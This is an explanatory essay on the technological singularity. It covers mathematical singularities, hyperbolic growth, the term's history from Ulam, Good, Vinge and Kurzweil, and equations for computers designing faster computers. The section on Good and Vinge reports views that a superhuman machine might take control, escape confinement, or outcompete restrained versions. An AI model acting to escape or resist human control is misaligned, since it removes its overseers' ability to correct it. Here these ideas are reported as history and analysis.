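# The technological singularity: runaway self-improvement and the limits of prediction

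## What is a singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress breaks with the patterns of the past. In the most familiar version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine builds a better one still, and before long the leading intellects on Earth are no longer human. Writers disagree about which part of this story the term refers to. Some mean the speed of the change, some mean the arrival of minds above the human level, and others mean that nobody living beforehand could foresee what comes after. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature. In one of them, almost the opposite of the rest, the singularity is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow.

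The word "singularity" came to technology from mathematics and physics, where it has older and narrower meanings. Much of the confusion about the technological singularity comes from those meanings.

### The word in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving in the regular way it does elsewhere. The standard example is 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is some fixed date. The value is 1 a year before T, 12 a month before, 365 a day before, and about 31.5 million a second before. At t = T the formula requires dividing by zero, so the function has no value there, not even infinity.

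A point can also be singular without anything becoming infinite. The absolute value of a number is its size without its sign, and its graph is a V. At the bottom of the V the function has an ordinary value, zero, but it has no slope, because the line falls at a rate of one on the left and rises at a rate of one on the right. Mathematicians call that corner a singularity too. Vinge (2005), the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the word's use for technology, explained in a talk that he chose it in this wider sense, meaning a place where some regularity disappears, but not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

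If computing power doubled every two years for half a century and then began to double every two months, the curve of progress would have a corner. By analogy with mathematics, that corner would be a singularity, even though every quantity stayed finite.

### The word in physics

Einstein's general theory of relativity treats gravity as a curvature of space and time. According to *Black Holes*, a chapter of a Lumen Learning astronomy course, if the collapsing core of a very massive star has more than about three times the mass of the Sun, nothing in the theory can stop the collapse. The calculation ends with matter at infinite density in zero volume. The curvature grows without bound towards that centre, and an astronaut would feel it as a tidal force, the difference between the pull on the feet and on the head.

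The astronaut's path also ends after a finite time on the astronaut's own watch, and the model cannot be enlarged to continue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes an incomplete path like this as the most widely accepted mark of a singularity, but acknowledges that physicists have no entirely satisfactory strict definition. Many physicists conclude that general relativity stops describing the world at that point. Others trust the theory and accept singularities as a surprising but consistent feature of the universe. The first interpretation is the one that fits the analogy with technology. In the same talk, Vinge described a physical singularity as a place where the rules change profoundly and where what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

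A singularity is different from an event horizon, which is the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light or other signal can reach the outside. According to LibreTexts, an online textbook library, someone in free fall crosses the horizon in a finite time and feels no gravitational field while crossing. The equations still work at the horizon and inside it, until close to the centre. A physicist outside therefore cannot observe the interior but can calculate a good deal about it. Physicists also discuss hypothetical "naked" singularities, which have no horizon around them, so the breakdown would be visible from outside.

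People who write about technology tend to confuse a black hole's event horizon, which hides what lies behind it, with the singularity at its centre, where known physics breaks down. On the "event horizon" view of the technological singularity, there is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present-day forecasters can say little. The name suggests that what lies beyond this point is hidden. But the usual argument is that forecasters' current models would no longer apply there, which is much closer to the problem at the centre of the black hole. The difference matters because forecasters with a good theory could still describe what they cannot observe, while being able to observe it would not make a failed theory useful.

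### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth does not produce a singularity, though casual talk of one often rests on the observation that technology grows exponentially. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. However fast it grows, it increases by the same factor every decade and has a finite value on every date. The "knee" where the curve seems to shoot upward depends on the scale of the graph, and extending the vertical axis to larger values moves the knee to a later year.

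In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The hyperbolic one follows 20/(20 − t), a scaled version of the earlier example with T set at year 20.

| Size reached | Exponential: years for the latest doubling | Exponential: date | Hyperbolic: years for the latest doubling | Hyperbolic: date |
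|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | year 10 | 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | 10 | year 20 | 5 | year 15 |
| 8 | 10 | year 30 | 2.5 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | 10 | year 40 | 1.25 | year 18.75 |
| 32 | 10 | year 50 | 0.625 | year 19.375 |
| 1,024 | 10 | year 100 | about 0.02 | year 19.98 |

For the first ten years, an observer would have trouble telling the exponential quantity from the hyperbolic one. By the tenth doubling, the exponential quantity still takes a decade to double, while the hyperbolic one takes about a week. The hyperbolic doubling times (10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) add up to 20 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings before year 20. The difference comes from the strength of the feedback. When an exponential quantity doubles, it grows twice as fast, while a hyperbolic one, in this simplest case, grows four times as fast.

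Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves for growth to reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose successive doublings take 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ years and so on, which is ten years divided by one, two, three, four. The sum of these times eventually passes any number, so the growing quantity is still finite at every date. Double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, behaves in roughly this way. AISafety.info, a project that publishes introductions to AI safety, points out that different versions of the singularity have assumed exponential, double-exponential or hyperbolic growth. Of these three, only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

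When a formula reaches infinity, the right conclusion is that the formula fails there. The formula in the table has no value in year 20, and in year 25 it gives −4, which is impossible for an economy's output or a stock of computers. A real quantity that had followed the curve up to year 19 would have to leave it before year 20, because some material ran short, because factories and experiments take time that no one can keep halving, or for a reason missing from the model.

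A hyperbolic curve can fit the present and the near future well even if it goes wrong later. Sandberg therefore objects, rightly, to dismissing the whole subject because infinities are unphysical. Economists who model growth have often picked equations that rule out a finite-time infinity from the start, but he argues that no one needs a growth model to hold for all time. Treating T as a forecast of infinite progress is also a mistake, though Sandberg found few if any authors who do so. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom singularities are "mathematical idealisations" that do not occur in reality but do foreshadow an abrupt change of regime, so a great deal could still happen in year 19 even if nothing becomes infinite at T.

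### Moore's law and the vocabulary of self-improvement

The best-known example of exponential growth in technology is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. In 1975 Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, put the interval at about two years. The law describes a pattern in the industry's history, and no principle of physics guarantees it. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by 32 in a decade and by about a thousand in twenty years.

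Moore's law is a claim about components, and more transistors do not automatically make a machine more capable. When Vinge asked what would happen if the singularity failed to arrive, he suggested, half as a joke, that the maximum effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what machines can do. He listed symptoms of such a world: large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical research on new hardware.

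Better chips can lead to runaway improvement only if the improvement feeds back into the process that produces it. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own design, or its successor's, and the improved system is then better at making the next round of improvements. Without that last condition, self-improvement is not recursive. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code and run faster afterwards. But it still uses the same optimisation methods, so a second pass gains almost nothing.

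An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement would cause. The British statistician I. J. Good named it in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and would design even better ones. Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the strong form of the idea to a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement would lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size.

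Recursive self-improvement can occur without an intelligence explosion, since it might run slowly, at least at first. AISafety.info adds that a sudden jump to superintelligence could also happen without recursive self-improvement, if human researchers made a large enough advance by ordinary means. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called takeoff. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, and Vinge expected that people might still be arguing afterwards about when it began and ended. He suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs. Most later writers allow it days or months.

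Superintelligence means an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the term standard, offers a preliminary definition along these lines. In a sceptical discussion of Bostrom, the AI researcher Wilks (2019) notes that he concedes the definition is vague. Part of the vagueness is about whom the machine is being compared with. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" interchangeably, have in mind systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, which is a much stricter standard than surpassing the best individual. Thousands of people working together routinely design modern aircraft and everything in them, which no one person could do, so a machine could be better than every living engineer and still be less capable than the engineering profession as a whole.

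### Three claims under one name

Someone who predicts a singularity may be predicting one or more of three things, namely that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that the aftermath cannot be predicted. Bostrom had separated claims of this kind by 1998, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

Superintelligence could arrive without progress speeding up. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year, starting far below the human level and eventually passing it. People might still think progress had accelerated. If they notice small differences in ability near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, the machines would seem to stand still for decades and then leap ahead.

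Growth can also accelerate without superintelligence. In some models of long-run growth, a larger human population produces more ideas, and better technology then supports a larger population. This feedback makes growth hyperbolic.

Unpredictability, the third claim, fits poorly with the others, because a person who firmly believes the first may have reason to reject it. Yudkowsky's example is people who extend smooth curves of technological change, such as Moore's law, far into the future to predict when each invention will arrive. If nobody can foresee what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, nobody can justify extending today's curves to 2099. An intelligence explosion would also undermine these predictions, since progress would run ahead of the curve. He argues that the three ideas support each other in their mild forms but tend to contradict each other in their strong forms.

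The third claim also needs more support than a poor record of forecasting. Wilks remarks that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne were often wrong about the future and sometimes right. Their errors came from ordinary ignorance, not from superintelligence, and better evidence can reduce such ignorance. A prediction horizon in the strong sense would be a limit that no evidence available beforehand could move.

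## Who applied the word to technology, and what did they mean?

The claims about speed, superintelligence and unpredictability were not originally combined. The oldest text Vinge knew of associates "singularity" with accelerating progress and does not mention thinking machines. I. J. Good made the argument about machines that design machines but did not call the result a singularity. Vinge connected the word with superhuman machines in the early 1980s, and within a few years others were using it for things he had not meant.

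### Ulam's one sentence

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957. The following year, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam gave one sentence to a conversation they had had about technology. Its quickening pace and the changes it was making to the way people live seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on.

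Vinge credited the word itself to von Neumann. He may be right, but the phrase in Ulam's article could be either man's. Ulam put quotation marks around the previous sentence, in which von Neumann wondered whether humanity might lose its present curiosity about science, but not around the sentence about the singularity. He also named no date or mechanism. Elsewhere in the article, Ulam describes von Neumann's work in his last years on a theory of automata and the workings of the nervous system, but doesn't connect it to the singularity.

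In mathematics, a function with an "essential singularity" behaves much more wildly near that point than 1/(T − t) does near T. The standard example is e raised to the power 1/z, near z = 0. Its value is about 22,000 at z = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. If z can also be a complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value in any region around zero, however small. In this technical sense, the term is nearer to unpredictability than to infinite speed. But Ulam did not explain it, and he may have meant "essential" only as an ordinary adjective.

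Ulam did use another term from the same branch of mathematics a page later, when he compared von Neumann's way of forecasting to "analytic continuation". This method extends a function beyond the region that its original formula covers, but it cannot supply a value at an essential singularity. Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War as amazingly correct, but von Neumann also thought a new calamity was extremely likely soon after the war, and it never came.

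### Good's argument, step by step

The idea that machines would overtake people was already circulating. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, includes a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Muehlhauser traces the first version of the intelligence explosion to a lecture Good gave at IBM in 1959. In the passage, which Stafforini reproduces in an online collection of quotations, Good said that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology and would no longer need to work. Whether this ended in utopia or human extermination would depend on how the machines handled things, so Good thought the important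 task was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It is only a few sentences long. Broken into steps, Good's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
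2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

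This argument is simple and elegant, but Gizmodo is wrong to call it a "proof". The definition in step 1 compares the machine with any one person, not with a team. If 500 engineers built the first ultraintelligent machine, it might still be a worse designer than all 500 together, and so could not yet improve on its own design. Running several hundred copies of the machine might make up the difference, if the hardware were cheap enough, but that is an extra premise. Step 4 also requires the premise that each machine improves on the last by enough, and quickly enough, to keep the process going, and Good gave no rate of improvement.

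The proviso in step 5 is odd. Good hoped that the machine would tell people how to control it, rather than assuming that they would know. But the machine would have to be cooperative already to do so. Without that cooperation, the conclusion about the last invention does not follow, even if the explosion does.

Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought one would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He guessed that the first machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. About the later ones, which ultraintelligent machines would design, he asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He meant that the engineering principles of later machines were unpredictable, and he did not extend this claim to history as a whole.

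### Vinge makes superhuman intelligence the essence

According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, Vinge was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and had published science fiction since 1965. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a 2001 interview in which he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that things would be very different soon after anyone created an intelligence equal to a human's. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

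Vinge put this idea into print in January 1983, in a column for *Omni*. He later called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. It compares the coming transition to the breakdown at the centre of a black hole, where space-time is knotted, rather than to the event horizon, which other people later associated with him. His evidence came from science fiction, whose writers, he thought, could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Anyone who set a story more than a century ahead, in his view, needed a nuclear war along the way to keep the world intelligible.

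Vinge gave the full statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center in March 1993. In the abstract of *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly different version published in the *Whole Earth Review* the same year, defined the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models and "a new reality rules". Technology would bring this about by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

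Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might together wake up as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The interface between person and computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself. The first three routes depend on better hardware. Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement in hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

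Good had written only about machines, so this widened the idea considerably. Vinge suspected that networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would reach superhumanity more easily than AI would, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. However, Good's feedback argument does not apply equally well to all four routes. A human brain does not run faster with each generation of hardware in its interface, and genetic improvements take effect only once children grow up. These routes could therefore lead to superhuman intelligence without a sudden runaway.

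Vinge argued for fast progress by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run "what-ifs" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would make a similar jump beyond people. Vinge therefore treated fast progress as a consequence of superhuman intelligence, not as the definition of the singularity.

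Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is different in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. His definition of the singularity covers both kinds, but most of what he wrote about its strangeness concerns the strong one.

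Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence and remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress", not the creation of superhuman intellect. Vinge thought normal progress alone would bring only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He expected that if superhuman minds proved impossible, hardware improvement would start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further gains. People might remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In the conversation Ulam reported, acceleration itself leads to the break, whereas Vinge thought the acceleration would end without superhuman minds.

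In the 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said they shared the idea that the situation would become unknowable. That goes further than Ulam, who wrote that human affairs could not continue as people know them. Someone could believe that and still have definite ideas about what would replace them.

Vinge also complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge wrote, would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The complaint seems a little unfair, since Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and his conclusion depends on the machine being docile. Their real disagreement is about whether anyone could keep it docile. Vinge thought that a confined superhuman mind would find a way out, and that rules strict enough to restrain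 it would also make it less able than unrestrained rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions.

Vinge's own use of the word was ambiguous. In his 1993 essay, the essence of the singularity is superhuman intelligence. But in a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he said he used the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Someone who expected superhuman machines but denied that they would be unknowable could cite the essay to say that a singularity was coming, and the interview to say that it was not.

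### The meaning drifts

Other writers had loosened the definition even earlier. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1989 story from *Analog*, Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction", in which a character credits the idea to Vinge and describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people. This description leaves out the superhuman mind, which Vinge thought essential, and is close to the conversation that Ulam remembered.

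The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its largest audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He meant a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Its central event is a merger in which people take more and more computing into their bodies and brains, until most of their intelligence is no longer biological. This resembles Vinge's interface route, except that Kurzweil spread it over decades and placed it on a curve, with 2045 as the date. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, which the dictionary also quotes, loses this gradualness by attributing to Kurzweil a "moment" when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind or stronger.

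### The 1998 discussion

By the late 1990s there had been thousands of conversations about the singularity, but the economist Robin Hanson thought that most of them ranged too widely to examine anything. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes his attempt to do better. Hanson invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's idea, and he was one of the 13 who did. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Good were also invited but did not contribute comments. After Vinge answered the comments, anyone could join an open discussion from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for using technology to go beyond human limits.

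The idea of infinite growth drew an immediate objection from Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, who said that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the runaway. He is right about the mathematics. If a quantity x grows at the rate x², it reaches infinity at a finite date. If x³/1000 is subtracted from the growth rate, a quantity that starts small levels off at 1,000 instead. When x is 10, the extra term reduces growth by only one per cent, so an observer could easily miss it.

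But the objection does not apply to Vinge's claim. He agreed in his reply that his version did not imply that anything becomes infinite. When Peter McCluskey, another commentator, complained about the mathematical overtones of "singularity," Vinge conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness.

In his comment, Nick Bostrom separated the concept into three claims. He called them "verticality" (progress would be so fast that its curve would look almost vertical), "superintelligence" (there would be superhuman minds) and "unpredictability" (the aftermath could not be foreseen). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true but the aftermath proved predictable, people could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged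 its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another.

Vinge replied that verticality was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. A superintelligence that changed the world slowly would therefore still count as his kind of singularity, though not the kind he expected. Bostrom used the word similarly. He considered a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that can build almost anything from molecules up) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he would not call it a singularity, because people would still need years to solve the design problems. He thought there might still be a singularity with superintelligence but no nanotechnology. He was doubtful about unpredictability and thought it unfortunate that some people had made it a defining feature.

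Anders Sandberg, whose later survey found nine meanings, had at this stage distinguished three. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book on the subject, set them out in his comment:

- In the *transcension*, people become something more than human, by augmenting themselves or by moving their minds into computers, and what they turn into is unknowable.
- The *inflexion point* is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.
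- The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which present-day people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

These are pictures of the future more than separate claims, and they do not exactly match Bostrom's list. The transcension combines superintelligence with unpredictability. The prediction horizon involves only unpredictability, and Vinge said that it was part of what he had wanted to convey. The inflexion point involves neither. It concerns speed, but it marks the point at which growth is fastest and begins to slow. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, yearly growth is greatest when the quantity is at half its final level, and the percentage growth rate has been falling since the beginning. A singularity of this kind would be the year of fastest improvement in history, with as much improvement still to come as had already happened.

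Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three because discussions of it often end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. Many of the commentators shared his impatience with this. Vinge was used to critics doubting that machines would ever reach the human level, but he noticed that objections to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable were more common here. In reply, he defended a milder version, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable, though he admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim.

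### Three schools that do not agree

In 2007 Yudkowsky, who had been one of the thirteen commentators, sorted the field again, this time into three schools of thought, each with its advocates, a modest core claim and a strong claim. "Accelerating Change" is the school of Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so people who expect the next decades to resemble the last will underestimate them. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates for future inventions. "Event Horizon" is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction, and its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. "Intelligence Explosion" is the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that improved intelligence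 can be used to improve intelligence further, and its strong claim is that this process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

The core claims support each other because self-reinforcing change could produce a technology for improving minds, the improved minds could improve the technology, and the outcome would be strange. Each pair of the strong claims, however, conflicts on a different point.

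Extending a smooth curve contradicts the event horizon only if the curve continues past the arrival of superhuman minds, to 2099 for instance. Vinge himself extended the hardware trend to estimate a date for the singularity, which was consistent because he stopped the curve there.

Moore's law records what human engineers achieved, so extending its smooth curve into the future assumes that designers will keep working at human speed. An intelligence explosion would break that assumption. If machines took over the work in 2030 and cut the doubling time from two years to one, the old curve would be too low by a factor of about 24 billion by 2099, even with no further speed-up. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time would keep shrinking, so the error would be larger still.

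Yudkowsky's own school conflicts with the event horizon, though he did not spell this out. To predict that self-improving minds will reach superintelligence quickly, and before they run into physical limits, is to forecast what happens once people are no longer the most intelligent. Even a forecast with so few details would be impossible if that period were absolutely unpredictable.

The classification works better for claims than for people. Yudkowsky listed Vinge only under the event horizon, yet Vinge's 1993 essay also contains Good's feedback loop, in which still more intelligent entities arrive on a still shorter time scale. Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning of "singularity" and credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had used it in print 25 years before the *Omni* column, in a sentence about accelerating change. Vinge does seem to have coined the phrase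 "technological singularity", and in 1993 he described superhuman intelligence as the essential part of it.

The table sets the main authors against Bostrom's three claims.

| Author | Extremely fast progress | Superintelligence | Unpredictable aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Yes | Absent | Unclear; human affairs could not continue in their familiar form |
| Good | Yes, once machines design machines | Yes | Only for the design principles of later machines |
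| Vinge | Yes, as a likely effect of superintelligence | Yes, as the essence | Yes; in 1998 he defended a milder form |
| Kurzweil | Yes, along exponential curves | Yes, through a merger of people and machines | Not in the strong form |
| Bostrom, in 1998 | Plausible | Yes, as a likely development | Doubtful |
| Sandberg, in 1998 | Acceleration for at least a few decades | No firm position | Critical, because the claim ends inquiry |
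| Yudkowsky, in 2007 | Yes, through an intelligence explosion | Yes | Not in the strong form, which conflicts with his own school |

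## How could computers that design faster computers run away?

I. J. Good's argument is about machines that become more intelligent, but a simpler version requires only that they become faster. If the designers of computers are themselves programs, better hardware speeds up their work, so they produce the next hardware sooner. This version doesn't require a definition of intelligence or a way to increase it. It is simple enough that several writers have put it into equations, which reach infinity at a finite date under assumptions that are easy to state but mostly hard to believe.

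### Solomonoff's infinity point

The earliest of these models comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes a series of milestones that ends with machines many times more capable than the whole computer science community. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that hardware equal to a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. He used ten thousand such machines to represent the community. They would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and, after ten halvings over forty years, about $100 million.

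The model starts at that point and follows two quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is c. The computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start, and time t is in years:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the number of artificial researchers grows as fast as spending allows. R is the rate of spending, scaled so that R = 1 would buy one human community's worth of computing in a year at the starting price. In the second equation, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, and one twice as large would halve it every two years.

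The equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the waiting time as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because human scientists keep lowering the price in the meantime.

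Solomonoff's example was a budget of $10 million a year (R = 0.1), which puts the "infinity point" after about 11 years. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that an infinity of this kind usually shows that the equations stop being valid as it approaches. Of his assumptions, he least trusted the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had continued only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. But he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely.

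Even hundredfold growth would require very rapid hardware replacement. The cost of computing halves every 4/c years. When c reaches 10, shortly before the tenth year, that means about every five months. When c reaches 100, some six weeks before the infinity point, it means every two weeks. People would then have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of hardware every two weeks, and neither equation includes any time for manufacturing.

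### Yudkowsky's four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument without calculus. In a November 1996 post to the Extropians' mailing list, he wrote that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He also had an argument based on hardware alone, which also opens his essay "Staring into the Singularity" from the same year. A short blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005), quotes the lines. Yudkowsky starts from the claim that computing speed doubles every two years, which he takes to mean two years of work. If computers do the work, speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the designers experience them.

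Suppose that artificial designers start out at human speed and that each doubling of computer speed takes them two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on the new computers, so the second takes one calendar year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time stays below four years however many doublings there are, so computing speed passes every finite value before the end of year four.

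Robin Hanson (1996) objected on the list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. But in 1998 he called Yudkowsky's argument the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing guaranteed that the doubling time would last forever, or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human engineers. But he also thought the scenario left out the strongest effect, greater intelligence, because it only made the designers faster, and he regarded it as the least that might happen.

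### Adding a factory

The four-year sum is correct only if new chips exist as soon as their design is finished. The table adds a fixed six months of fabrication to each generation, and the designers must wait for the new chips before they begin the next design.

| Doubling | Designers' speed | Design time | Finished with no delay | Finished with six months' fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | year 2 | year 2.5 |
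| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | year 3 | year 4 |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | year 3.5 | year 5 |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | year 3.75 | year 5.75 |
| 5th | 16× | 6½ weeks | year 3.875 | year 6.375 |
| 10th | 512× | about a day and a half | year 3.996 | year 8.996 |
| 20th | 524,288× | about 2 minutes | just before year 4 | just before year 14 |

With the six-month fabrication delay, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four. As design time approaches zero, growth settles into one doubling every six months, or a factor of four each year. This is much faster than Moore's law, and computing speed would rise about a millionfold in 14 years. But the growth is exponential, so speed remains finite at every date.

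Whether growth settles down depends on the rule that designers wait for their chips. By the tenth generation, they finish a design in less than two days and then wait six months for the chip. If they could use that time to work out the next several generations on paper, the factory could skip the intermediate ones, each delivery would bring more than one doubling, and growth would keep accelerating. It still wouldn't reach infinity at a finite date, because designers running at a finite speed can finish only a finite number of designs in six months. How far ahead they can work depends on how much they can learn about a chip without making it. Engineers find out whether a new manufacturing process works by running it, and designers who have to do that can't get many generations ahead.

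The four-year runaway therefore needs all of the following:

- All of the design work speeds up with the hardware. If a tenth of the original two years went on work that did not, such as negotiating with suppliers, no doubling could ever take less than about ten weeks.
- Each doubling costs the same amount of work as the one before. If each cost twice as much, the faster designers would only just keep up, and every doubling would take two years.
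- Nothing waits on factories or experiments. Any fixed delay, even a day, removes the infinity.

The absence of an infinity is little comfort, because with a delay of one day per generation, ten doublings would still take only four years and ten days.

### How little feedback is enough?

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how strong the feedback has to be. He assumed that computer power V depends on "world knowledge" W as V = e^W, with units chosen to avoid constants. Each fixed addition to knowledge then multiplies computer power by the same factor. He considered three ways knowledge might grow.

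| Who adds to knowledge | Equation | Computer power |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number of unassisted people | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| People, gradually overtaken by computers | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

In the second and third cases, time runs from negative values up to zero. The third, which Moravec considered the most realistic, gives very little warning. If computing power doubles every two years under Moore's law, then 14 years before the infinity, computers are less than one per cent more powerful than Moore's law alone would make them. Three years before it, they are about 55 per cent more powerful.

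Moravec defended V = e^W by pointing to independent innovations, whose gains multiply. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a new processor layout might get twice the computation from the same number of circuits, and a new kind of circuit might fit twice as many into the same space. Together they give a factor of eight rather than six. But he thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing.

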